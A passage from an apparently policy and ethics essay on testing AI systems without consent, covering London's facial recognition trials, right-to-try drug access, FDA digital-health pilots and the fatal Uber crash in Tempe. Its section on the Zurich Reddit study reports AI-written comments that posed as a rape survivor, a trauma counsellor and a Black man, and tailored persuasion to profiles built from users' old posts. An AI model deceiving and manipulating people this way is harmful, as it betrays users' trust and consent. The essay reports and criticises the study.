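4. If a test is valuable, harmless and impossible with consent, the organiser may run it without asking.

The law contains versions of the claim that asking for consent would spoil the test and the claim about harm, but it does not require the knowledge gained from the test to be valuable. An authority could refuse to approve a pointless test, but the exception itself would not rule it out.

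The condition on harm bars police who rely on the exception from acting on the results, even correct ones. If software correctly recognises a wanted man and officers arrest him, the outcome has a negative effect on him, even if everyone else welcomes it. Police may run the software silently, see what it would have flagged and delete the faces, but they have seldom limited real trials in this way.

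### Live facial recognition in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. When the software reported a match, officers decided whether to stop the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

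Of the 42 matches analysed, police staff dismissed 16 as not credible. Officers went after the other 26 people and lost four in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person. The other eight were correct matches, which is 19 per cent of the 42.

The police preferred another figure, about one false alert for every thousand faces scanned. The two figures are compatible. If 10,000 people walk past and two of them are on the watchlist, the software raises about ten false alerts and at most two correct ones, so at least five alerts in six are wrong. The police figure describes the small chance that a random pedestrian triggers a false alert, while Fussey and Murray's describes how far an officer should trust an alert, which matters more to someone the police have just stopped.

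Such figures are valuable, and they support the first premise. The trials clearly fail the premise about harm, because officers mistakenly stopped 14 people. Fussey and Murray also criticised the police for mixing research with ordinary operations. The force was testing the software while looking for suspects, so it could not keep the results from affecting the people it scanned.

Researchers could have obtained some of this knowledge from people who had agreed to take part. In a later study for the police, published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, placed about 400 volunteers among the crowds at live deployments and put their photographs on the watchlist. It could then measure how often the software recognised the volunteers, without anyone needing to stop a stranger. The rest of the crowd had not volunteered, so this did not solve the problem of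 consent for them.

A warning would have spoiled other measurements. If the police want to know how many wanted people they would catch on an ordinary Saturday, advance notice may keep those people away. Asking for consent can therefore prevent this kind of test, but police are also most tempted to act on its results.

The Metropolitan Police moved from trials to regular use of live facial recognition in early 2020. In August that year, the Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Ed Bridges that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require the consent of passers-by, and forces could continue under tighter rules.

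At the start of 2026, England and Wales had no statute written for live facial recognition. Police relied on their general common-law powers, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. In December 2025, more than nine years after the first London trial, the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. By then the trials had produced evidence about the software, but Parliament had not decided whether the police should have it.

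### The Reddit persuasion study

Researchers at the University of Zurich relied much more heavily on the claim that asking for consent would spoil the test. For about four months from November 2024, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to any comment that does, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

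The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received a second AI model's guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's earlier comments. A third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments, checking them first. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human users' comments.

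An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in April 2024. It called this study exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum, whose rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators later complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

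After collecting their data, the researchers told the moderators about the study, and the moderators informed the members in April 2025. The researchers argued that a realistic test of AI persuasion was possible only if people didn't know about it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

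The researchers were right that labelling each comment as an experiment would have changed the result, because people read an argument differently when they know that software wrote it to persuade them. But consent does not require the organiser to reveal everything at the moment of the test. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short online debates. The participants agreed to take part without being told in advance whether they would debate another person or GPT-4, an AI model. Knowing this would have spoiled the result. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, it was the more persuasive one 64 per cent of the time.

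The Zurich design was more realistic than a set debate with paid volunteers because it studied people discussing their own views on a forum. The researchers could have kept much of that realism by recruiting forum members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. Those members would probably have been less typical than the whole forum and a little more suspicious, so the evidence would have been weaker, but it would still have been possible to get. When organisers say that consent would destroy a test, they usually mean that it would weaken the evidence in this way, which is a much less compelling reason for not asking.

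Asking for consent can also prevent a test because too many people refuse. A police force might want to scan everyone entering a station and find that half of them would say no. Their refusal would prevent the test as surely as a change in behaviour would, but consent exists to let people refuse. The FDA made this distinction for emergency research, where it would not let a waiver replace permission that people would have refused. Article 60 does not make this distinction, and its wording could cover a test that fails only because people do not want to take part.

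The Zurich study is also harder to defend on harm than the university's first response suggested. Probably few users suffered measurable harm, but people discussed sexual violence with what they took to be a survivor, and a model built profiles of users from their old posts. Members of a forum that depends on sincere argument also learned that they could not tell who was sincere. The AI Act's exception would not have helped the researchers, because it covers only law enforcement. Article 60 would probably not have applied either, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of those includes systems for influencing votes but not systems for persuasion in general. Genicot and Moraes found that the Act does not specify whether anyone may test systems that are not high-risk in the real world outside a sandbox.

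### Whether a harmless test still needs permission

Suppose a police test does no harm. The software scans a crowd, nobody acts on the alerts, and the organisers delete all the face data that evening. The argument then depends on its final premise, that a valuable and harmless test may go ahead without consent if requiring consent would prevent it.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything clean and undamaged, so that you never find out. He has not harmed you, but most people would agree that he has wronged you, because the decision to let him in was yours. If that is right, showing that a test is harmless is not enough to justify running it without consent.

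Defenders of the exception can argue that people expect less privacy in the street than at home. Researchers count pedestrians and time queues without asking anyone, and few people feel wronged. This argument works for a test that collects only what any passer-by could see. Facial recognition goes further, because it measures a face and checks it against a list of suspects. In the Bridges case, the courts accepted that this interferes with the right to private life even when the police delete the data almost at once. The interference can still be justified, but the organiser has to justify it, and showing that nobody was hurt is not enough.

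American rules for low-risk research show more clearly what justifies going without consent. An ethics review board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver will not harm the "rights and welfare" of the people studied. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards. The police exception has counterparts to most of these conditions, but Article 60 does not require anyone to inform the people tested.

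That omission weakens the existing conditions. People who do not know about a test cannot complain that it affected them, and they cannot look it up because police tests go into the closed part of the register. Deleting their data protects their privacy, but it may also remove the evidence that the software flagged them and that an officer treated them differently as a result. The organiser has promised that the test will have no negative effect, and is also best placed to know whether it did. A sealed record that an independent inspector could open, and a public notice after the test, would let others check the promise without warning anyone in advance.

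### Signs, opt-outs and terms of service

Organisers who cannot ask everyone often put up a notice and treat those who carry on as having agreed. People can consent without saying so, as the members of a meeting do when the chair asks for objections to a proposal and nobody speaks. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976) that silence counts as consent only if people know that the situation calls for their consent, have a reasonable time and a reasonably easy way to object, and would not suffer too much for objecting.

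The London police put up signs, handed out leaflets and said that avoiding the cameras was not an offence, but Fussey and Murray found that officers sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious. At a trial in Romford, in east London, in January 2019, a man covered the lower part of his face as he walked past. Officers stopped him and photographed him anyway. He swore at them, and they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. The fine was for his conduct after the stop, but he would not have been stopped if he had let the camera scan him. Anyone who saw this had reason to doubt that they were free to refuse, whatever the signs said.

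Some places could offer a better opt-out. A hospital could test a camera system at one entrance and leave the next one free of cameras, with a clear sign where visitors can still choose. If both entrances are equally convenient and staff do not care which one people use, those who walk past the camera have arguably accepted it. This would still not satisfy Article 61, which requires a dated record of each person's consent and a copy for that person. It also depends on there being another route, so it would not help someone whose only way to work crosses the test area.

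Terms of service, by contrast, record agreement from people who mostly do not know what they agreed to. Facebook's researchers wrote in their 2014 paper that users had given informed consent to the experiment on emotions by accepting the company's data policy. But people accept such terms to open an account, often years before anyone has designed the study, so they cannot have weighed its purpose or risks. In the Reddit case the terms counted against the researchers, because the forum's rules gave members reason to expect that nobody would run such an experiment on them. Under the Commission's recital, consent to the processing of personal data does not count as consent to a test.

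Notice is still worth giving because it lets people take another route, ask questions, and later connect something that happened to them with the trial. But it is a mistake to count notice as permission. That mistake will be tempting under Article 60a, which requires the consent of a trial's "subjects", because nobody can collect signatures from every pedestrian near an experimental car. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* gives the Act's definition of a subject as a person "who participates" in the testing. Authorities will probably take this to mean the people in the car, and give pedestrians a sign at most. If a state decides that the risk to pedestrians is small enough to impose without their agreement, it should defend that decision openly rather than claim that they consented by crossing the road.

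## Access before proof

Pedestrians near an experimental car may wish they could refuse the trial, but some seriously ill patients want an unproven treatment that the law keeps from them. American courts and legislators have argued for decades about whether these patients should have access, and defenders of AI pilots now make a similar case for access for people who cannot get a doctor.

### Expanded access

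*Expanded access* is the use of an unapproved treatment outside a clinical trial by a patient with no satisfactory alternative. The treatment may be the same one being tested in a trial, but the purpose differs. Researchers run a trial to learn about the treatment, so a volunteer may receive a placebo or standard care instead. A doctor uses expanded access to treat one patient, who knows what they will receive.

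The regulation, reprinted in LegalFix's *Requirements for all expanded access uses*, requires the FDA to find that the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no comparable or satisfactory alternative, that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease, and that supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could lead to its approval. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), a condition that is not fatal can still be serious if it substantially affects daily life and persists or recurs.

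The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026) explains that several parties must agree before an individual patient gets the drug. The doctor first asks the company that makes it. If the company is willing, an ethics review board and the FDA each review the request, and the patient must give informed consent. One member may act for the whole board. In an emergency, the FDA can authorise treatment by telephone, and the doctor notifies the board within five working days of starting it. The FDA can refuse a request but cannot make a company supply the drug.

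### What the Right to Try Act removed

Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) created a second route that bypasses both the FDA and the ethics board. Forty states had already passed related laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that led the state campaign, wanted to remove government from the patient's decision altogether.

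| | Clinical trial | Expanded access | Right to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Learning about the drug | Treating the patient | Treating the patient |
| Who qualifies | People who meet the trial's criteria | Patients with a serious condition and no satisfactory alternative | Patients with a life-threatening condition who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial |
| FDA permission | Required | Required | Not required |
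| Ethics review | Required | Required, but may follow treatment in an emergency | Not required |
| Consent | Required, with rare exceptions | Required, with rare exceptions | Required in writing |
| Company's agreement | Required | Required | Required |

Some limits remain. The drug must have completed phase 1, the first round of human testing, and still be in active development, and the FDA must not have put its trials on hold. A doctor must certify that the patient qualifies, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for the certification. The patient must consent in writing, but the Act does not list what the doctor has to disclose, and it lifts the FDA regulation that lists those disclosures.

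The Act also bars the FDA from using these patients' outcomes to delay the drug's approval or count against it, unless a senior official finds them critical to judging the drug's safety. The company, however, can ask the agency to consider the outcomes, which makes it easier for good results to enter the review than bad ones.

Congress removed most of patients' legal remedies along with the advance check. Patients cannot sue a manufacturer over a drug it supplied in compliance with the Act, even for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. They can sue doctors and pharmacists only on those grounds. A dying patient who takes a badly made drug may therefore have no one to claim compensation from. Utah, by contrast, kept the remedies for harm when it lifted the advance check on Doctronic.

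### How many patients use each route

The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* covers the fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the latest available. In that time the agency received 17,964 new single-patient applications for drugs and biological products and allowed 17,806 of them, or 99 per cent. More than half arrived in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 the agency allowed 2,261 of 2,288. Through a similar route for medical devices, it approved 722 of the 732 single-patient requests that it assessed outside formal device studies that year.

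Use of the right-to-try route is tiny by comparison. Companies reported supplying 12 drugs between 2018 and 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, or at most 21 different drugs, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. Companies must also tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the agency does not publish the number. President Trump has said that the law saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), a review by FactCheck.org, found nothing to support this, and the White House offered no figures. The review also cites a survey of 238 cancer doctors, in which 46 per cent had tried to use expanded access and 14 per cent the right-to-try route.

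The 99 per cent figure covers only requests that reached the FDA, usually after a company had agreed to supply the drug, so it leaves out patients whom companies turned away. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far". The Act therefore removed the need for FDA permission, which was seldom refused, but left companies free to turn patients away, as they often did. Large companies also have little reason to bypass the FDA, because they will later need its approval. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the law and now says it failed, though he credits the campaign for it with making more people aware of expanded access and pushing the FDA to simplify its form.

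### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

Campaigners had tried the courts before they turned to legislatures. The Abigail Alliance, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, asked the FDA in 2003 to let companies sell some drugs after phase 1. When the agency would not agree, the Alliance sued. It claimed that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left have a constitutional right to decide, with their doctors, to seek a drug that the FDA considers safe enough for substantial human testing.

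A trial court rejected the claim in 2004, but a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted it in May 2006. Judge Rogers wrote the opinion and Judge Griffith dissented, as the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs and Washington Legal Foundation* records. The full court then set that ruling aside, reheard the case, and ruled against the Alliance by eight votes to two in August 2007, according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007). This time Griffith wrote for the majority and Rogers dissented. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

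The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007) depended on how the court described the right that the Alliance claimed. If the Constitution does not mention a right, American courts give it strong protection only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history. The Alliance argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked. The majority replied that governments had regulated drug safety since colonial times, and that passing phase 1 does not show that a drug is safe.

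The Alliance also appealed to self-defence, arguing that someone with cancer may take great risks to survive, just as the victim of an attack may. The majority answered that self-defence covers reasonable force, which is not comparable to taking an unproven and possibly unsafe drug. A patient's right to refuse treatment did not support the Alliance's case either, because protection from unwanted treatment does not entitle anyone to a product.

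Rogers thought the majority had defined the right too narrowly. In her view the right was to try to save one's own life, and past regulations showed only that governments sometimes had good reasons to limit it. She would have made the FDA prove that its reasons were strong enough. The majority objected that a right so broad could put almost any rule affecting a patient's chances under the same scrutiny.

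The court did not decide whether early access is good policy, and it left the Alliance free to make its case to Congress and the FDA. Congress passed the Act in 2018 but specified that it creates no entitlement. Even the 2006 ruling would only have stopped the government from interfering, without obliging any company to supply a drug.

### The argument for access

Without the constitutional law, the case for access before proof has this form:

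1. The person has no adequate alternative.
2. The treatment offers a plausible benefit.
3. The person accepts the risk.
4. Access does not destroy the evidence that other people need.

If all of this is true, the authority should let the person have the treatment.

Patients with no alternative treatment have less to lose by trying an unproven drug. Critics reply that they still have something to lose, since a toxic drug can take the three good months someone has left. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1979, when it held that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the terminally ill, if no possible benefit offsets its potential to injure or kill. Supporters can accept this and still say that a reasonable person might trade three months for a chance of three years. The lack of alternatives therefore supports letting patients take greater risks, but it does not make every risk acceptable.

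The usual objection to the second premise is that access gives patients false hope. A phase 1 trial normally involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety. The D.C. Circuit cited an estimate that only 5 per cent of cancer drugs entering clinical trials win approval. It also cited trials in which seemingly promising drugs killed people, including a trial of flecainide, a heart drug that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later proposed removing from Doctronic's list. Defenders of access reply that hope is not false if the patient knows the odds, and that a small chance may be worth taking when death is otherwise certain. But after phase 1 nobody knows the odds for a particular patient, and the person describing them may have a financial interest in the treatment. The approval rate is only a rough guide, since many patients don't benefit from approved drugs and a few may benefit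 from a rejected one.

Lack of information is a better reason than desperation to worry about patients accepting the risk. Critics doubt that a desperate person chooses freely, but that objection would also stop frightened patients from agreeing to dangerous surgery. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told FactCheck.org that the FDA can draw on confidential results from other patients and require changes to a treatment plan. The patient and the doctor may never see those results. FDA review can therefore protect patients from a risk they did not know they were accepting, which weakens the claim that removing that review respects their choice.

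The fourth premise protects future patients. If anyone could buy a drug after phase 1, few people would join a trial that might give them a placebo, and doctors might never find out whether the drug works. But access does not harm a trial if the patient could not have joined it. Under expanded access, the FDA must find that access will not interfere with trials, and under right to try, a doctor must certify that the patient cannot join one. Expanded access receives roughly 2,300 applications a year across all diseases, so it is unlikely to leave many trials without enough patients.

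Companies fear that a death among very sick patients will count against their drug. But the US Government Accountability Office found only two cases in which the FDA had put trials on hold because of adverse events in expanded access, according to the Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access*. Right to try carries a greater risk of losing evidence. The FDA's proposed reporting rule did not require companies to look actively for serious side effects, according to the Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

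The argument is therefore convincing for a small number of patients with very few options, particularly when someone independent has checked the drug and the plan. It weakens as access widens, because more of those who qualify have something to lose and more could have joined a trial.

### Does a shortage of doctors count?

Defenders of Utah's pilot apply the argument to people who are running out of tablets and have no doctor to renew their prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, alongside national figures of 9.7 to about 25 per cent. It added that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas the software could renew a prescription in minutes.

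By the same estimate, nearly four in five adults in Utah have a provider, and the pilot is open to them as well. People without a regular doctor also have other ways to renew a prescription. A pharmacist may be able to give an emergency refill, and a video visit with one of Doctronic's own doctors costs $39, compared with $4 for the chatbot. The higher price can be a real obstacle, but their situation is very different from that of a cancer patient for whom no treatment exists.

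Utah could also remove much of the obstacle by subsidising the video visits, funding more clinics or letting pharmacists renew more drugs. A shortage of this kind can still count, even though a state could neglect a service and then cite the neglect as a reason to lift the rules that protect patients. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on Friday cannot visit a clinic that the legislature might have funded. Expanded access also covers some obstacles that people have made, since the FDA allows it for some patients who cannot get an approved drug because a safety programme restricts its supply.

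The answer depends on who is using the shortage as a justification. A patient may reasonably choose the best option available today, whoever is to blame for the lack of others. An authority that could provide a better option has a weaker claim, because it cannot treat the shortage as beyond its control when deciding how much protection to remove. It should first compare the exemption with other remedies of similar cost. If it still prefers the exemption, it should direct the trial at people who face the shortage and let the exemption lapse as the shortage eases. Utah has done neither. It could ask people at sign-up whether they have a doctor, which would add very little friction.

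An AI pilot can produce the evidence that others need, which is an advantage over giving out a drug alongside a trial. But limited supply restricts how many people can take an experimental drug before the results arrive, while a chatbot can serve a whole state at little extra cost. If most patients switch to the chatbot before the results arrive, researchers will have few people left to compare them with, and the state will find it hard to withdraw a service that so many depend on.

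### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

A federal programme applies the idea of access before proof to digital health more broadly. Under TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, the FDA promises selected manufacturers that it will not enforce certain requirements for their devices. It announced the pilot in December 2025 and began taking statements of interest in January 2026. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, it expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four areas:

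- early heart, kidney and metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, including diabetes
- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression and anxiety

The forbearance applies only to devices used in care under ACCESS, a new payment model that rewards providers for improving patients' health. ACCESS is part of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The main requirement the FDA may choose not to enforce is authorisation before a device goes on the market. Companies can also ask for relief from the rules on device studies, informed consent and ethics review boards. The FDA decides what to grant case by case.

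In return, manufacturers collect and report data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for full authorisation later. The FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk and requires that patients use the rest alongside clinician-supervised treatment.

The FDA named the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026, when ACCESS began. By 21 August there were four, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence Solutions offers a tool that helps clinicians adjust medication for patients with stage 2 hypertension, a more severe form of high blood pressure. SonderMind has an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, by telephone. Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI, for which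 the FDA has no formal device guidance.

TEMPO does not require a patient to lack alternatives. Approved treatments exist for all these conditions, and a patient with a good therapist could still use Limbic's service. The programme relies instead on the devices being low-risk. This is a reasonable substitute, because a patient need not be desperate to try a device that poses little risk. But these devices may not be low-risk. A bad change to a blood pressure prescription can cause a fall or a stroke, and an AI therapist may fail to notice that a patient has become suicidal. Clinical supervision reduces both risks, but only if the clinician notices the problem in time.

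The benefit is also less certain than patients may infer from the FDA's selection of a device. The agency considers whether a device can reasonably be expected to help, but its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) makes clear that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. The agency looks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published terms do not require a comparison group. Depression often lifts without treatment, so improvement among Limbic's patients would not by itself show that the calls had helped. TEMPO will still probably produce better evidence than right to try, since participating manufacturers have to collect results and eventually submit them.

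### Access or second-class care

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, defends its service as an answer to the shortage of mental health professionals, according to MedTech Dive. The worry is that wealthier patients will keep their therapists and doctors while everyone else gets the software.

If Doctronic renews prescriptions as safely as a clinic does, its lower price doesn't make it a second-class service, and a patient who pays $4 and saves a day's travel is better off. Even a somewhat worse service can help a person who would otherwise go without, and forbidding it for the sake of equality would harm that person without helping anyone else. This is the strongest argument for the pilots, and it holds as long as the software adds to the care people already have.

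The access argument for an exemption fails if the software replaces human care. Suppose a rural clinic has one nurse who handles renewals, and it cuts her job once most patients use a chatbot. Patients who liked the chatbot lose little, but those whose cases are too complicated for it now have nowhere to go. The clinic's managers may then cite the lack of a nurse as proof that the chatbot is needed. Results from the software's users would not show this loss of care, so an authority that justifies an exemption by access should also track how many human appointments remain and how long patients wait for them.

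Patients also need a way to reach a person. Doctronic's users may ask for a physician at any time, and a clinician oversees Limbic's calls. These arrangements protect patients only if the human help is prompt and affordable, because patients will often accept a $4 decision rather than pay $39 to question it.

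## Who bears the risk besides the user

The argument for letting people use an AI system before it has been proven safe depends on their accepting the risk for themselves, so it cannot justify a risk to anyone else. A patient who pays $4 for a chatbot to decide on a prescription renewal has chosen to use it. But if the chatbot renews a drug that has begun to make the patient faint, and the patient faints while driving, the chatbot's decision endangers people in other cars who never agreed to the risk.

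An AI trial can put four groups at risk: users, who request the service; operators, whom a company hires to supervise the system and step in when it fails; bystanders, who share a road, a ward or a network with the system; and the host community, which bears the sum of many small risks. Delivery robots may pose a negligible danger to each pedestrian but still injure a few people in the town each year. The table compares Utah's pilot with Uber's tests of automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

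| Group | Utah's prescription renewals | Uber's tests in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Patients who request a renewal | None, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers |
| Operators | Physicians who review the software's decisions | The person in the driver's seat |
| Bystanders | Anyone a wrongly medicated patient might injure | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
| Host community | Utah, especially counties short of doctors | Tempe |

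Operators agree to their job and are paid for it, but they may not know how much the system's design relies on them, and they risk being blamed when the system fails.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

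Arizona required very little of companies testing automated cars. A 2015 executive order let them start without applying for permission. A new order, signed 17 days before Uber's fatal crash, required a written statement from companies whose cars had nobody inside, but added no safety conditions for cars with an operator. State bodies told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber needed no exemption because Arizona had no safety rules for such tests.

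The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing this, and the company trained them to watch for it.

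The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, without alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

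The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brake commands. By December, before the car returned to the road, both systems could run together.

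The main remaining safeguard was the operator. Uber had used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one to run more cars. The operator spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. A camera in the car was filming her, but investigators found no sign that Uber had ever checked her recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy.

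### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

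The operator broke a rule she knew, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she had completed the same route 73 times, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Its vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that the crash was predictable and avoidable. A company that can foresee a lapse of attention and still removes the other protections bears more responsibility than the order of the NTSB's list suggests.

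About 300 people, including backup drivers, lost their jobs when Uber withdrew from Arizona in May 2018, KQED reported. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

### Why a user's consent is not enough

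Even if Uber had been carrying a passenger who had signed a detailed consent form, the form would have made no difference to what the company owed Herzberg. The general argument has three premises:

1. Exposing people to a risk from which the law would otherwise protect them requires a justification that holds for those people.
2. A person's consent can justify a risk only to that person.
3. Some exemptions expose people who have not consented.

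So those exemptions need some ground other than the users' consent.

A critic could say that the first premise proves too much, because ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to. The bioethicist Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that every driver imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian he passes. If everyone had a veto over such risks, you could be left with no permissible option. For example, a pedestrian might object to the slight danger of your driving to work, while the neighbour below might object to your staying at home because it slightly raises the chance that your floor collapses on him.

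Drivers need a justification for the risk they impose on others, though it need not be consent. They can point to driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, which the community adopted to keep that risk acceptable. An exemption may lift one of these rules, and the company running the trial then cannot justify its risk by appealing to the general acceptance of traffic.

Research ethics has no settled rule on bystanders that AI trials could adopt. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, an informal review of guidelines and scholarship, found that some sources hardly mention bystanders, while others favor stronger protections for bystanders than for participants.

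### A ceiling on risk

In 2016, American scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The volunteers could have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquito bites. An expert panel concluded that risks to third parties, who usually cannot know about, avoid or consent to them, are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero. According to The Hastings Center, the panel accepted that such a trial could be ethical in principle, but advised against this one because it was not clear that the trial would bring a vaccine much closer.

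A ceiling on risk to bystanders protects each of them however much others stand to gain, but it can shift the burden to participants. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that researchers can protect outsiders by strictly isolating volunteers while they are contagious, which is hard on the volunteers.

A near-zero limit on risk to bystanders is too strict for a road test, since ordinary driving would exceed it. A better limit for automated cars is the risk that pedestrians already face from human drivers. Nobody knows whether a new system meets this standard until it has driven a great deal, so the company has to use other protections in the meantime, such as closed tracks, low speeds and working automatic emergency braking. Uber tested on a closed course, but then drove on public roads at 45 mph with the Volvo's automatic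 emergency braking off.

### Social value and the use of bystanders

Researchers also defend risks by citing what society will learn. According to *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research*, scholars agree that research on people is acceptable only if it has social value. That requirement does not settle how much risk social value can justify.

The philosopher Helen Frowe argues in *Bystanders, risks, and consent* that the limit on risk to bystanders should rise with a trial's expected benefits. A trial risks harming its participants by *using* them, which is very hard to justify without their consent. Any harm to bystanders is only a side effect, and people may sometimes impose even serious risks as a side effect of helping others. An ambulance speeding to hospital, for example, endangers other road users without using them.

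This distinction works well for the Zika trial, in which infecting a volunteer's neighbour would have added nothing to the results, but less well for many AI trials. A company moves testing from a closed track to public roads largely because real pedestrians do things that engineers did not expect, and each encounter provides data. Uber gave its operators a tablet for recording unusual events. Pedestrians were therefore part of what the company was studying, although nobody had enrolled them.

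Frowe's defenders could answer that Uber used people's presence, not their injuries, since it would have preferred to hit nobody. But most drug companies would also prefer that no volunteer fell ill, and they still need the volunteers' consent. If a trial depends on bystanders for its data, the organisers cannot dismiss the danger to those bystanders as a side effect, and large expected gains do less to justify it.

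### Reciprocity

Most people drive, take taxis or receive deliveries, which is partly why they put up with the danger from other drivers. Over a lifetime, the risks they bear roughly balance the benefits they receive. A robotaxi company could similarly argue that residents who put up with its tests will later enjoy safer streets and cheaper rides.

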